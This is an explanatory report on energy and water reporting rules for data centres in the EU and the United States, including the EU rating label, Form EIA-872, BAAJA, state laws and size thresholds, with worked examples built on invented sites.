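The filings do not seem to have replaced outside estimates of total electricity use. The Commission's draft regulation on sustainability labels for data centres left blanks for how much electricity EU data centres had used in 2023. When the Commission presented the final text in September 2026, it relied on the International Energy Agency's figures of 68 terawatt-hours for 2024 and 114 for 2030, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The database of filings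 could not have supplied the total, because it leaves out most small sites and any larger ones that failed to file. It could still give a minimum, based on the sites that did file.

### How the database produces a label

The Commission's second step is a rating scheme that would give each data centre an electronic label like those on refrigerators. The database would generate the label from the operator's annual filing, without a separate application, and grade the site's PUE and WUE from A to G. The Commission set the boundaries between grades using the first round of filings and existing benchmarks.

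| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

A litre per kilowatt-hour is the same as a cubic metre per megawatt-hour. The formula in the March annexes mistakenly divided cubic metres by kilowatt-hours, which makes every result a thousand times too small. The invented site's 1.84 would have become 0.00184 and earned a class A rating. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the revised draft from July, gives the scale in litres per kilowatt-hour, which fits the classes.

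With its current figures, the invented site would get a C for energy and a G for water. It could improve the water grade by replacing evaporative cooling with dry coolers. Suppose this cut its water use to 5,000 cubic metres a year but raised its overhead from 1.8 to 2.6 megawatts. Its WUE would fall to 0.09, an A, while its PUE would rise to 1.39, a D. The label has no overall grade, so a buyer would have to decide which matters more. In a dry region, the second design may well be better, even though it uses more electricity.

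The rest of the label covers where the energy comes from, whether the site provides services to the grid, and whether it is "waste heat reuse ready". A site can be "ready" without delivering any heat, since the March draft requires only equipment such as heat exchangers and meters at the boundary. That is fair to an operator with no heating network nearby, but a reader could easily assume the heat is in use.

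The label does not give a site's total electricity use, as InfoCom notes. The March annexes include only a size category, and the largest category covers every site above 10 megawatts of installed IT power. A 12-megawatt building and a 500-megawatt AI campus could therefore have identical labels. The scheme is useful to a customer choosing between two colocation sites, but it is of little use to a grid planner.

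Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, argues against the scheme on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The geographic complaint has some merit, because a site in Seville has to meet the same PUE limits as one in Stockholm. To address this, the Commission provides a document with every label that explains how climate, size and age affect the grades. The March annexes also add the site's cooling degree days to the label. Both help experts, but most people who see a D grade will not check the site's climate.

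### Changes to the measurements

The rating scheme also changes some of the figures that operators file. The most important change is that they would measure IT energy closer to the computers, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings*. Linklaters reports that the July draft specified measuring it at the racks, and expects this to improve PUE values.

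Metering closer to the servers gives a higher PUE. The hypothetical site would go from 1.26 to about 1.30 and stay in class C. If its overhead were 0.2 megawatts lower, the same change in metering would take it from 1.23 to about 1.27 and from class B to class C, even though nothing in the building had changed. The new figure is more accurate, but anyone comparing it with earlier years would wrongly conclude that the site had become less efficient.

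The March annexes also change the PUE calculation by subtracting the electricity that heat pumps use to raise the temperature of reused heat, so operators would no longer get a worse PUE for supplying a heating network. Linklaters confirms that the July draft kept this deduction.

The March annexes would also widen the separate entry for backup generators to cover all on-site generation from fossil fuels. A data centre that ran on its own gas turbines would have to report how much of its energy came from them. The separate figure for drinking water would be replaced by one for fresh water, which includes rivers and groundwater.

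The rules for guarantees of origin changed most between the drafts. In March the Commission wanted these certificates to match the site's consumption in each 15-minute period and to come from the same bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale electricity price. The plant that generated the electricity could be at most ten years old when the site reported. Under the 15-minute rule, the invented site could have used solar certificates only for its daytime consumption, which is roughly half the total because its load is constant.

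The July draft dropped the time-matching requirement from the basic indicator and allowed certificates from any connected zone. A site could again buy solar certificates for its whole consumption and count the electricity it uses at night as renewable. The stricter conditions still apply to a separate figure for energy from new plants, which also appears on the label. That figure is a better guide to whether the operator's purchases add clean power to the grid, so it is a better starting point for readers interested in emissions.

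The final text adds nuclear energy. Mondaq's *Data Centres* calls this the main change from the draft and lists separate nuclear entries for certificates, power purchase agreements and on-site generation. These entries are used to calculate a new ratio, the Low-Emission Energy Factor, which counts nuclear and renewable energy together. The original renewable factor remains, so a French site that runs mostly on nuclear power could score high on the new factor but low on the renewable one.

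### Whether the label applies yet

The European Commission adopted the rating scheme on 21 September 2026 and published it that day as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It had planned to do so in the second quarter. After the Commission adopts a delegated regulation, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have two months to object, but they cannot amend the text. This is why some reports call the scheme adopted and others, such as The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, call it proposed.

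Parliament's industry committee discussed the scheme on 10 November, when the Spanish member Nicolás González Casares asked for consumption figures for each site. The text was still under scrutiny then, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*. The two-month scrutiny period, counted from adoption, ended around 21 November. Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) notes that Parliament or the Council can extend it by two months, which would take it to late January 2027, but it is unclear whether either did. As of December 2026, the scheme is therefore best treated as adopted but not yet in force, and the 2024 reporting rules still apply unchanged. If neither institution objects, the scheme takes effect twenty days after publication in the Official Journal.

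The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Operators would file their figures for 2026 by 15 May, and governments would have until August to check them. A label would be valid for a year. If a government confirmed its country's data late, the previous year's label could stay valid until 31 December at the latest. In 2027 there will be no earlier label to extend, so sites could be left without a label if their government is late.

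The first label would cover 2026, but the new rules could not take effect until that year was nearly over. An operator with meters only at the UPS cannot go back and measure that year's energy use at the racks. It could instead estimate the figure by subtracting typical cable and distribution losses from the UPS readings. The March draft allowed "well-founded" estimates where no recognised way of measuring exists, but it is doubtful whether that covers cases where the operator hadn't installed a meter.

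Operators have to give the label to anyone who asks, for instance by linking to the database. They cannot challenge a rating once the database has issued it, according to Legal 500, so they need to catch mistakes before they file. Smaller sites and sites that haven't opened yet may join voluntarily. An unopened site would file the values it expects to reach after two years of operation, then replace them with actual values from its first year. The final text exempts data centres that serve only defence and civil protection.

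A poor grade carries no penalty, but Linklaters expects the label to matter because lenders could use it to decide what counts as green finance, and public bodies could consider it when buying computing services. The Commission must review the scheme by 31 December 2028, and may then add an overall score, a measure of how efficiently the computers work, or compulsory audits. Audits seem the most urgent of these if money comes to depend on the grades, because operators supply all the data used to calculate them.

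### Minimum performance standards

The EU has no minimum efficiency standard for data centres as such, and as of December 2026 the Commission has not proposed one. ManagEnergy, the Commission's energy-efficiency service, announced in *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) that the Commission had opened a public consultation on the idea, which runs from 21 September to 14 December. National Law Review reports that a legislative proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027.

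The consultation asks which ratios a standard should use, with PUE, WUE, the energy reuse factor and the two energy-source factors as candidates. It also asks whether the standard should apply only to new data centres or also to renovated and existing ones. The second question matters more for operators, because builders can design a new site around a limit, but an existing site might need a new cooling system years before the old one wears out.

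A binding limit would also make the reporting rules matter more, because an operator's choice of where to measure could decide whether a site is legal. Under the label, measuring in a favourable place gains the operator at most a better letter. A limit of 1.25, for example, would rule out the invented site at any of the permitted metering points, but the version with 0.2 megawatts less overhead would pass if measured at the UPS and fail if measured at the racks.

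### Countries that go further

Germany already has such limits in its Energy Efficiency Act, which came into force on 18 November 2023, before any operator had filed with the European database. As passed, the Act covers sites with at least 300 kilowatts of connected electrical load, a lower threshold than the EU's, and requires reports by 31 March, about six weeks before the European deadline.

The German report contains largely the same information as the European one, including electricity use, the renewable share, and the quantity and temperature of waste heat. Operators send it to a national register, which passes the data on to the European database, and the Act also requires them to publish the information themselves. Operators that serve customers must tell each customer every year how much energy that customer's computing used. This is most useful to colocation tenants, who might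 otherwise never see the figures.

The Act's efficiency limits depend on when a site opened. Sites that opened before July 2026 need an annual PUE of 1.5 or less from July 2027 and 1.3 or less from July 2030. Newer sites must reach 1.2 within two years of opening. They must also reuse at least 10% of their energy, or 20% if they open from July 2028. The Act allows exceptions to the reuse requirement, for instance where no heating network can take the heat. The invented site would just meet the 2030 limit for older sites. If it were new, it would have to cut its overhead by a third, from 1.8 to 1.2 megawatts.

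These figures come from the Act as passed in 2023 and may change. The parties that formed Germany's government in 2025 agreed to simplify the Act and limit it to what EU law requires. The lower size threshold, the efficiency limits and the reuse quota all go beyond EU law, so they are the most likely to be removed. After the Commission's announcement in September 2026, National Law Review still listed Germany among the countries with minimum standards for new data centres.

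Spain has gone further on energy supply. In November 2026 its cabinet approved a decree requiring new data centres of at least 10 megawatts to get 80% of their annual electricity from specified renewable sources. They must also show that the clean generation tied to them covers 80% of their consumption hour by hour. The trade association SpainDC plans to challenge the decree in the Supreme Court and ask for its suspension, according to Sur in English's *Spanish data centre sector's association accuses the government of 'ideological retaliation'*. The decree is not a reporting law, but the annual totals that operators file with the European database would not be enough to prove compliance. An operator would need a year of hourly readings from its own meters and from the plants that supply it.

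## What must data centres in the United States report?

The United States has no counterpart to the European filing. As of December 2026, no federal rule in force requires commercial data centres in general to send the government an annual energy report. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) has proposed a survey, Congress has just ordered further data collection, and California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania have enacted their own requirements. The table sorts the main federal measures by legal status.

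| Federal measure | Status in December 2026 | Who would file | What the authority would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | Proposal of 27 November 2026 | Data centres | Annual energy use and features of the site |
| Section 2114 of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Law since 3 December 2026, not yet in operation | Probably utilities | Electricity use of computing sites |
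| Register of large loads | Reported as approved, probably for the PJM grid only | Utilities | Which customers draw 50 megawatts or more |
| Reliability standard for computing loads | Reported as filed, awaiting a federal decision | Not yet clear | Depends on the final standard |
| H.R. 6179 | Bill, introduced 20 November 2025 | Data centres and their utilities | Location, electricity use, on-site generation, power contracts |

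### The proposed federal survey

The proposed Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, would go to every American data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. EIA published the proposal on 27 November 2026 and is taking comments until 26 January 2027. It plans to run the survey every year from 2027, each time asking about the previous year.

The notice doesn't list the questions, according to Voltgrid News, and says only that they cover "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics". The voluntary 2026 pilots are the best guide to what that means. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed their topics as annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, type of data centre, year of construction, floor area, PUE, servers and cooling. The first questions also covered backup power and its fuels, according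 to CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

If EIA keeps PUE on the list, the form will have to specify a metering point. Otherwise American figures won't be comparable with one another, let alone with European ones.

The pilots' topics do not include water, reused heat or renewable certificates, all of which European operators must report. They also do not mention hourly readings, which Warren and her colleagues had asked for. EIA promises national statistics on electricity demand as well as energy use, so it may add a question about each site's peak demand.

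EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours a year on the form, or about 8.7 hours each. At its assumed labour cost of $94.94 an hour, that is $1,158,268 in total, or about $827 per respondent. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on AI computing would have taken at least 333 hours per company, based on the department's upper estimate of 15 companies reporting. An energy report is much less work because most of the answers are already on utility bills and meters.

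The estimate is plausible for a company that owns its building and its servers. For colocation operators, EIA could keep the burden down by letting them leave questions about servers blank or, as in Europe, extrapolate from part of their tenants' equipment.

The figure of 1,400 respondents looks low. The Texas water board lists 341 data centres, which would be nearly a quarter of that total, although some may be below 1 megawatt. Counts of all American data centres run as high as 5,000. If that many had to file, at the same 8.7 hours each, they would spend about 43,600 hours and $4.1 million a year. That would still be cheap for a national survey, but EIA would have to find another 3,600 sites to survey.

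### Would operators have to answer?

EIA seems to intend the survey to be mandatory, but it has not yet committed to that in the proposal. EIA's head, Tristan Abbey, said in the April letter that he planned to develop a "nationwide mandatory survey" through the notice and comment procedure that EIA has now begun. Voltgrid News found nothing in the November notice about whether operators would have to respond.

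The omission does not necessarily mean that EIA has changed its plan. The procedure comes from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how federal agencies collect information. Under its rules, an agency must tell respondents whether a form is voluntary or mandatory and, if mandatory, under what authority. EIA therefore has to decide which it is before sending out the form, even though the first notice did not specify.

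One reason for doubt is that EIA describes the new survey as the annual part of its statistics on commercial energy use. If the survey is modelled on EIA's existing survey of commercial buildings, only energy suppliers would have to answer, contrary to Abbey's letter.

EIA can probably compel operators to answer. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets it demand information from businesses engaged in "major energy consumption". An operator at the bottom of the range might dispute that description, though the operator of a 100-megawatt site could hardly do so. A site with a constant IT load of 1 megawatt uses 8,760 megawatt-hours a year before cooling, about as much as 800 American homes.

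After the first 60 days of comments, EIA still has to send the form to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publish a second notice, which opens another 30 days of comments. OMB has up to 60 days from the submission to decide. If EIA submitted the form the day after the first comment period closed, OMB's deadline would be 28 March 2027. EIA will need longer than a day to consider the comments, so data collection looks more likely in the second half of 2027. A new annual survey of manufacturers is further along in the same process, with its second notice published on 5 May 2026.

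Nobody has to fill in the form until OMB approves it and gives it a control number. The Paperwork Reduction Act protects people from penalties for ignoring a federal form without a valid number. The slow approval process also helps EIA, because after two rounds of comments operators could hardly call the survey rushed, as cryptocurrency miners did with theirs in 2024.

### The act of December 2026

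President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*. The act is mainly about permits for pipelines, power lines, mines and other large projects. Akin's *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) reports that two senators from each party unveiled it as S. 5653 on 30 September. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 and the House passed it 249 to 176, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026).

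Section 2114 deals with reporting on data centre load. The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which describes the bill as it stood before the Senate vote, explains that the section covers electricity customers whose main purpose is to house computing, network or storage equipment. It excludes computers that only support another business on the site.

Accounts of the final version differ on who would supply the data. The Institute for Energy Research's *Permitting Reform Is Passed with Votes of Both Democrats and Republicans* describes an instruction to EIA to collect data from large computing sites, which sounds like a survey of operators. 商傳媒, summarising an article on the legal website JD Supra, reports that EIA must add computing sites to Form EIA-861, on which utilities report their sales, revenue and number of customers each year. Most likely, both accounts are right and EIA would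 collect data about the sites from the utilities that serve them. But the Form EIA-861 requirement rests on a second-hand report, so it is less certain than the general instruction to EIA.

If the link is right, operators would not have to file anything new. A utility that now counts a data centre among its commercial or industrial customers would have to report that data centre's electricity separately. The data should be fairly complete, because utilities have responded well to EIA before.

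But a utility can report only the electricity it sells. If the invented site from the earlier examples generated 30% of its electricity with its own gas turbines, its utility would report 47,830 megawatt-hours instead of 68,328. EIA also surveys power plants, but that survey covers a generator of at least 1 megawatt only if the generator or the facility it serves is connected to the grid. A data centre that ran entirely on its own turbines, with no grid connection, could be missing from both the utility reports and the power plant survey.

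The act itself may widen that gap. Environmental groups argued that faster permits would encourage data centres with on-site power, according to Mother Jones. If they are right, more of the sector's electricity will bypass the utilities just as Congress begins to collect data from those utilities. EIA would then need reports from the operators even to calculate a national total.

EIA could check the operators' forms against the utilities' reports. Suppose utilities in one state reported selling 40 terawatt-hours to data centres, while the operators' forms showed purchases of only 34. EIA would know that the forms missed about 15% of the electricity, provided both surveys used the same definition and threshold. Utilities could also supply the complete list of data centres that EIA lacked in its first pilot. Form 861 collects totals for groups of customers, and adding another total would not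 produce that list, so EIA would have to ask for each site's name and address.

Utilities may well not report on data centres until 2028, when they file their data for 2027. In August 2025 EIA proposed a three-year extension of its ten electric power surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and adding a new set of questions would normally require another round of notices.

Another part of the act gives utilities a reason to keep detailed records much sooner. The Legal 500 describes the bill as barring a utility from charging other customers for any cost, including new power plants and local lines, that it incurs only because a data centre load of 20 megawatts or more has connected. To comply, the utility has to separate what it spends on each large site from what it would have spent anyway. The National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) confirms that the signed act changes who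 bears data centre costs. The utilities' records would serve rate regulators rather than EIA, and they would be little help in measuring efficiency, because cost depends as much on the state of the local grid as on the site's electricity use.

The act also sets up an Energy Department programme to help state, local and tribal governments assess how a proposed data centre would affect energy, water and costs, according to the Institute for Energy Research. A town could use that help to check a developer's forecast.

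### Rules for the largest loads

Federal grid bodies are also working on rules, mainly to keep the power supply reliable. 商傳媒 reports two with a threshold of 50 megawatts. In the first, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that meet the threshold in a register of large loads. The article describes this as part of the PJM system, so it probably applies only in PJM's territory.

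The second comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which has sent FERC a reliability standard for data centres that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at more than 100 kilovolts, the voltage of long-distance transmission lines. NERC's standards become binding only once FERC approves them, so this one was still a proposal in early December 2026.

The standard could be more useful to grid engineers than any annual survey. To address events like the one in Virginia, a reliability standard can require information on how each site reacts to a sudden change in voltage, or limit that reaction. NERC's May 2026 alert already requires the utilities and grid operators that receive it to report what they have done, but such an alert does not bind data centres that NERC has not registered.

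Neither rule would cover the whole sector, because even in the Harvard-led study of hyperscale data centres, at least half the sites are below the threshold. Planners in PJM could use the register to see where the biggest customers are, but not how much of their electricity goes to cooling.

FERC also opened six proceedings in June 2026 on how data centres connect to the grid and who pays for the transmission lines. The proceedings cover the rules for studying applications, power plants built alongside data centres, and cheaper service for customers willing to cut their demand on request, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026). None of these subjects is a reporting duty, although all depend on good figures for demand.

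PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centres $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four annual auctions for generating capacity. The 46% that Broadband Breakfast gives as data centres' share of energy consumption is probably their share of these auction costs, because $29.4 billion is about 46% of $63.6 billion. Their share of PJM's electricity consumption must be much smaller, and a mandatory survey would help to establish it.

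### Bills in Congress

EIA can probably run a compulsory survey without a new law, so the main argument for a bill is that it would last. If the agency started a survey on its own initiative, a later administrator could drop it. A statute could also settle in advance whether operators have to answer and which figures they must supply. Maksimov wants such a law to require separate figures for the different parts of a facility's consumption. But Congress rarely updates such laws, so a list of required figures that suited the computers of 2026 might still bind EIA long after those computers had been replaced.

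H.R. 6179, which Representative Stephen Cohen introduced on 20 November 2025, would require much more information than either EIA form. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines with more than 100 kilowatts of installed IT power, a tenth of the threshold for Form EIA-872, would have to report annually. Their reports would cover the site's location, electricity consumption, on-site generation, fuels and contracts for buying power, according to a summary by congress.wiki (2025), a website that tracks legislation. The Environmental Protection Agency and EIA would collect the information together.

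The bill's best feature is that it would also require reports from the utilities serving these sites. An agency could then compare the two reports for each address. If the utility had sold the invented site 47,830 megawatt-hours and the operator reported using 68,328, on-site generation, which the operator would also have reported, should account for the difference. If a site appeared only in the utility's report, its operator would have failed to file. Form EIA-872 and a revised Form 861 could provide a similar check on national totals, but only H.R. 6179 would build in a check on individual sites.

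Details of power contracts would also help in estimating emissions, because an electricity total does not show whether the operator has paid for a new wind farm or takes what the grid supplies. But the terms of these contracts are among the most commercially sensitive facts about a data centre, so companies would resist disclosing them most.

The low threshold is harder to justify. A site with a constant IT load of 100 kilowatts uses 876 megawatt-hours a year before cooling, and 60 such sites would match the IT load of the hypothetical site. Thousands of companies with modest server rooms might have to file reports that add little to the national total. EIA could estimate these smaller sites' use from a sample and keep the full survey for larger sites.

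Two other bills, H.R. 9183 and S. 4727, succeed a 2024 bill that proposed voluntary reporting. A third, H.R. 9372, concerns measurement standards, which could settle questions such as where operators must meter IT energy.

All these bills have little time left, because any that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress under new numbers, and any progress would be lost. H.R. 6179 had not moved since the day it was introduced.

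### State laws

States have acted faster than Congress, and they can ask for figures at stages when no federal agency is involved. Under California's AB 1577, the developer gives estimates at the permit stage, another filing follows when the site's power is connected, and the operator submits data every year, broken down by month.

The first stage gives local officials an estimate while they can still refuse or change the project. These early estimates are often too high because developers plan for a full building. If the developer of the invented site had assumed that all 10 megawatts of its IT equipment would run at full power, with a PUE of 1.30, it would have estimated 113,880 megawatt-hours a year (13 megawatts × 8,760 hours). The site uses 68,328 megawatt-hours, or 60% of that.

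California's planners could learn little from one comparison of a developer's predicted use with the site's actual use, but a few dozen would let them work out how much to reduce the next developer's estimate. These comparisons are the strongest point of the three-stage design, and neither the European database nor the proposed federal survey includes them. They will take several years to become useful, since a site that applies for its permit in 2027 may not have a full year of readings before the end of the decade.

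Monthly figures would show planners how much the weather affects a site's energy use. Suppose the invented site's overhead falls to 1.4 megawatts in January and rises to 2.2 in July, while its IT load stays at 6. The site would use 5,506 megawatt-hours in January and 6,101 in July, and its PUE would rise from 1.23 to 1.37. An annual report would show only the average PUE of 1.30. Even monthly totals would not show the site's peak demand.

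New Jersey requires reports twice a year. For a fast-growing site, these are more useful than annual reports because the state would see a new hall filling up within months. They show less about seasonal changes than California's monthly data. If each report covered half a calendar year, both would include cold and warm months, which would hide much of the difference between winter and summer.

Pennsylvania's reporting requirement is in HB 1924. Texas has a narrower requirement, an annual water survey. The grid operator's 2026 audit was much broader, but it was not a permanent requirement for operating sites.

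These laws create extra work for a company with sites in several states. An operator would have to prepare monthly figures for a data centre in California and half-yearly figures for one in New Jersey, and from 2027 it may also have to send EIA annual figures for both. It can add up monthly readings to get the half-yearly and annual figures, but differences in definitions are harder to deal with. If one state counted electricity from on-site turbines and another counted only purchases from the grid, nobody could add the states' figures together. States could avoid this by adopting the definitions in Form EIA-872.

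## Which facilities must report, and who files?

A reporting law has to define a data centre, set a size threshold, and specify whether neighbouring buildings, existing sites and computing other than AI count. It also has to specify which company files the report. European and American drafters have made these choices so differently that the same building could be subject to reporting in Germany but not in California.

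Three invented sites help to show which choice matters where:

- The **server room** is in an insurance company's head office and serves only that company. Its machines have 400 kilowatts of installed IT power. With cooling, the room would need 640 kilowatts at full load, and it draws 384 on average.
- The **colocation site** has an IT load of 12 megawatts and a PUE of 1.4, so it draws 16.8 megawatts in total.
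- The **two AI buildings** stand side by side and share one grid connection. Each can draw up to 30 megawatts, including cooling, and one company runs both.

### What counts as a data centre

Most definitions include parts of buildings, so a server room can qualify. For its 2026 pilots, EIA counted "dedicated buildings or delineated portions primarily housing computer servers". The definition for its proposed Form EIA-872 is similar and also includes backup power and cooling equipment, according to 商傳媒. The insurer's server room would qualify by facility type because it has walls and its own cooling, but two racks in the corner of an open-plan office probably would not.

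An earlier version of California's AB 1577, as summarised by the California State Assembly, defined a data centre as a room, or part of one, with a load above 10 kilowatts and above 20 watts per square foot. The density threshold separates server rooms from offices full of desktop computers. If the insurer's room measured 4,000 square feet, its machines would draw 100 watts per square foot, while an office with one 150-watt computer per 150 square feet draws one watt per square foot. Anyone with a floor plan and a list of equipment could have applied this test.

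The final law defines a data centre by its purpose, where an earlier version used density. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), a data centre is a facility, or part of one, that houses computing equipment "for the primary purpose of processing, storing, or distributing electronic data". The law excludes any "facility with an electrical capacity of less than 10 megawatts".

These two provisions work poorly together when the data centre is only part of a building. Suppose a factory with a 12-megawatt supply contained the insurer's 400-kilowatt server room. The room is "part of a facility", and the facility is above 10 megawatts, so on a literal reading the factory would have to report. The legislature is unlikely to have intended this, and the California Energy Commission, which will collect the reports, could resolve the problem by counting only the capacity that serves the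 data centre.

Telephone exchanges and cable hubs also store and distribute data, so a test based on purpose could include them. Telecommunications companies opposed AB 1577 for this reason, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Data centers* (2026), and the final law exempts their facilities along with several kinds of public site. But the exemption is for facilities that provide telecommunications to the public. It is less clear whether an exchange would still be exempt if a telephone company rented half of it to tenants with AI servers.

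Another new Californian law, AB 2469, requires a water supply assessment before a city or county may permit the construction of a data centre. The law does not define "data centre", and Mondaq (2026) notes that it has no size threshold either. A city would have to decide whether a new office block containing the insurer's server room was a data centre. That may work for permits, which officials handle one at a time, but an annual report needs a definition that thousands of companies can apply to themselves.

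### The size threshold and its unit

The thresholds differ by a factor of 500 and measure different things. The last column below converts them to installed IT power, assuming that the building is full of computers and that its power supply allows for a PUE of 1.3.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | What it measures | Roughly equal installed IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6179 | Bill, introduced November 2025 | Above 100 kW | Installed IT power | 100 kW |
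| German Energy Efficiency Act | In force since November 2023, may be cut back | 300 kW | Connected load of the whole site, without redundancy | 230 kW |
| EU regulation 2024/1364 | In force since June 2024 | 500 kW | Installed IT power | 500 kW |
| Form EIA-872 | Proposal of 27 November 2026 | 1 MW | IT design capacity | 1 MW |
| California's AB 1577 | Signed 21 September 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | 10 MW | Electrical capacity | 7.7 MW |
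| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 | Bills, introduced June 2026 | Above 50 MW | Rated capacity or peak load, AI sites only | 38 MW |

The German threshold applies to the power that the site's connection can supply, including power for cooling. "Without redundancy" means that if a site has two complete supply lines and one is a spare, only one counts. A 300-kilowatt connection can run only about 230 kilowatts of computers, so Germany's figure is further from the EU's than it looks.

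The European Commission instead adds up the "nominal power demand" of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. This total changes whenever someone installs or removes a machine. EIA's proposed measure, IT design capacity, should not, because it describes what the building can support. A new hall designed for 5 megawatts but holding only 400 kilowatts of machines would be above EIA's threshold and below the EU's. IT design capacity is also easier to find in a colocation building, since the operator has the building's plans but may not have a list of its tenants' machines.

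The EU lets operators who can't determine installed IT power report rated IT load instead, but the regulation does not specify whether they should also use rated IT load to decide if they have to report. The answer could affect whether the operator of a half-empty building has to file.

AB 1577 does not define "electrical capacity". It most likely means the whole facility's capacity, because the law has a separate phrase for the computers alone, "installed information technology equipment electrical capacity". The legislature also dropped wording from the Assembly's earlier version that applied its 500-kilowatt threshold to installed IT equipment. The invented colocation site is above the 10-megawatt threshold on either reading. If its IT load were 8 megawatts instead of 12, it would draw 11.2 megawatts in total and would have to report only if cooling counts towards the threshold.

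The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (H.R. 9183, 2026) covers a site if either its rated capacity or its peak load is above 50 megawatts. Rated capacity is normally the higher figure, so it usually determines whether a site is covered. A site rated at 60 megawatts would be covered even if its operator used batteries to keep peak load at 49.

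These measures can differ widely at a single site. The invented data centre from the earlier sections would need 13 megawatts to run its computers and cooling at full power, and its installed IT power is 10 megawatts. It peaks at 8.4 megawatts on a hot afternoon, and its average IT load is 6 megawatts. A 9-megawatt threshold would include the site under the first two measures but not the other two. Comparing thresholds is therefore of little use without knowing which measure each one is based on, and a law that sets a threshold in megawatts has to specify what the operator should measure and when.

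### Buildings on the same site

The two AI buildings would have to report under H.R. 9183 only because it counts neighbouring buildings together. Each building is below 50 megawatts, but together they reach 60. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) includes groups of facilities on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and Senator Markey's office (2026) presents the House and Senate versions as a single act.

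The Senate text does not require the buildings to have the same owner or operator. In Northern Virginia, competing companies have data centres next door to each other. If two competitors ran the two AI buildings, the pair could still count as one 60-megawatt AI data centre. But the duty to report falls on "an entity that operates an artificial intelligence data center", and neither company would operate both buildings. Limiting the rule to buildings under common control would solve this, though a developer could then put each building in a different company.

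The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Harm Data Centers Act* (2026), a bill on electricity rates, uses an electrical test instead. It covers facilities "behind a single point of interconnection" if their combined peak demand is above 50 megawatts. The AI buildings share a connection, so it would count them together. If they had separate connections, this bill would not cover them, but H.R. 9183 still would. The electrical test is easier to apply because the utility knows what each connection serves, but the geographical test is harder to avoid. A drafter could count buildings together if they meet either test.

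For Form EIA-872, a campus counts as one facility if its buildings share power and cooling systems, according to 商傳媒. Three 400-kilowatt buildings that share both would each be below EIA's 1-megawatt threshold, but they would have to report because together they have 1.2 megawatts. Both AI buildings are far above 1 megawatt, so the rule affects only whether their operator files one form or two. That could depend on the cooling, which they may not share.

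The EU's approach is less clear. Its regulation treats "one structure or a group of structures" as a single data centre, but it also describes a campus as a facility that houses more than one data centre, each with its own report. Two neighbouring buildings with 300 kilowatts of installed IT power each would have to report if they counted as one data centre, because their combined 600 kilowatts exceeds the 500-kilowatt threshold, but not if they counted as two. The regulation gives no test for telling these cases apart, and it describes a campus only in its preamble, which does not bind operators as the articles do. A shared UPS or cooling plant would be a sensible sign of a single data centre.

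The EU does not add together the power of sites in different places when deciding which must report. A bank with ten 400-kilowatt server rooms in ten cities has 4 megawatts of installed IT power in total, but does not have to report to the European database.

California's AB 1577 has no explicit rule on whether several buildings count as one data centre. It requires filers to report "any physical addresses associated with the operation of the data center", so its drafters evidently expected one data centre to have several. The person who files must oversee the "entire data center facility", which suggests that buildings under one management belong together. A developer with three 8-megawatt buildings could still argue that each is a separate facility.

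### Existing sites and sites that grow

The EU and EIA treat old and new sites alike, which is the only way to get a national total. In California, AB 1577's annual reports also cover existing data centres, according to Mondaq, but the estimates for local agencies accompany permit applications, so a site that already has its permits won't have to provide them.

A further filing, due when a data centre's power is connected, lists the site's name, addresses, floor area and the peak capacity the developer requested from the grid. Existing sites were connected years ago, and the law's list of annual data omits these details, so the Energy Commission will have to ask for at least the name and address in the annual form. The Commission has no deadline for setting up either process, so the law can take effect on 1 January 2027 before operators have any form to fill in.

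Sites can also cross a threshold after they open. Suppose an EU data centre has 300 kilowatts of installed IT power from January to June and 800 from July. Its average over the year is 550 kilowatts, which the operator would report. But the regulation does not specify a date or period for the 500-kilowatt threshold, and the site was below it on 1 January. The natural solution would be to apply the threshold to the average as well.

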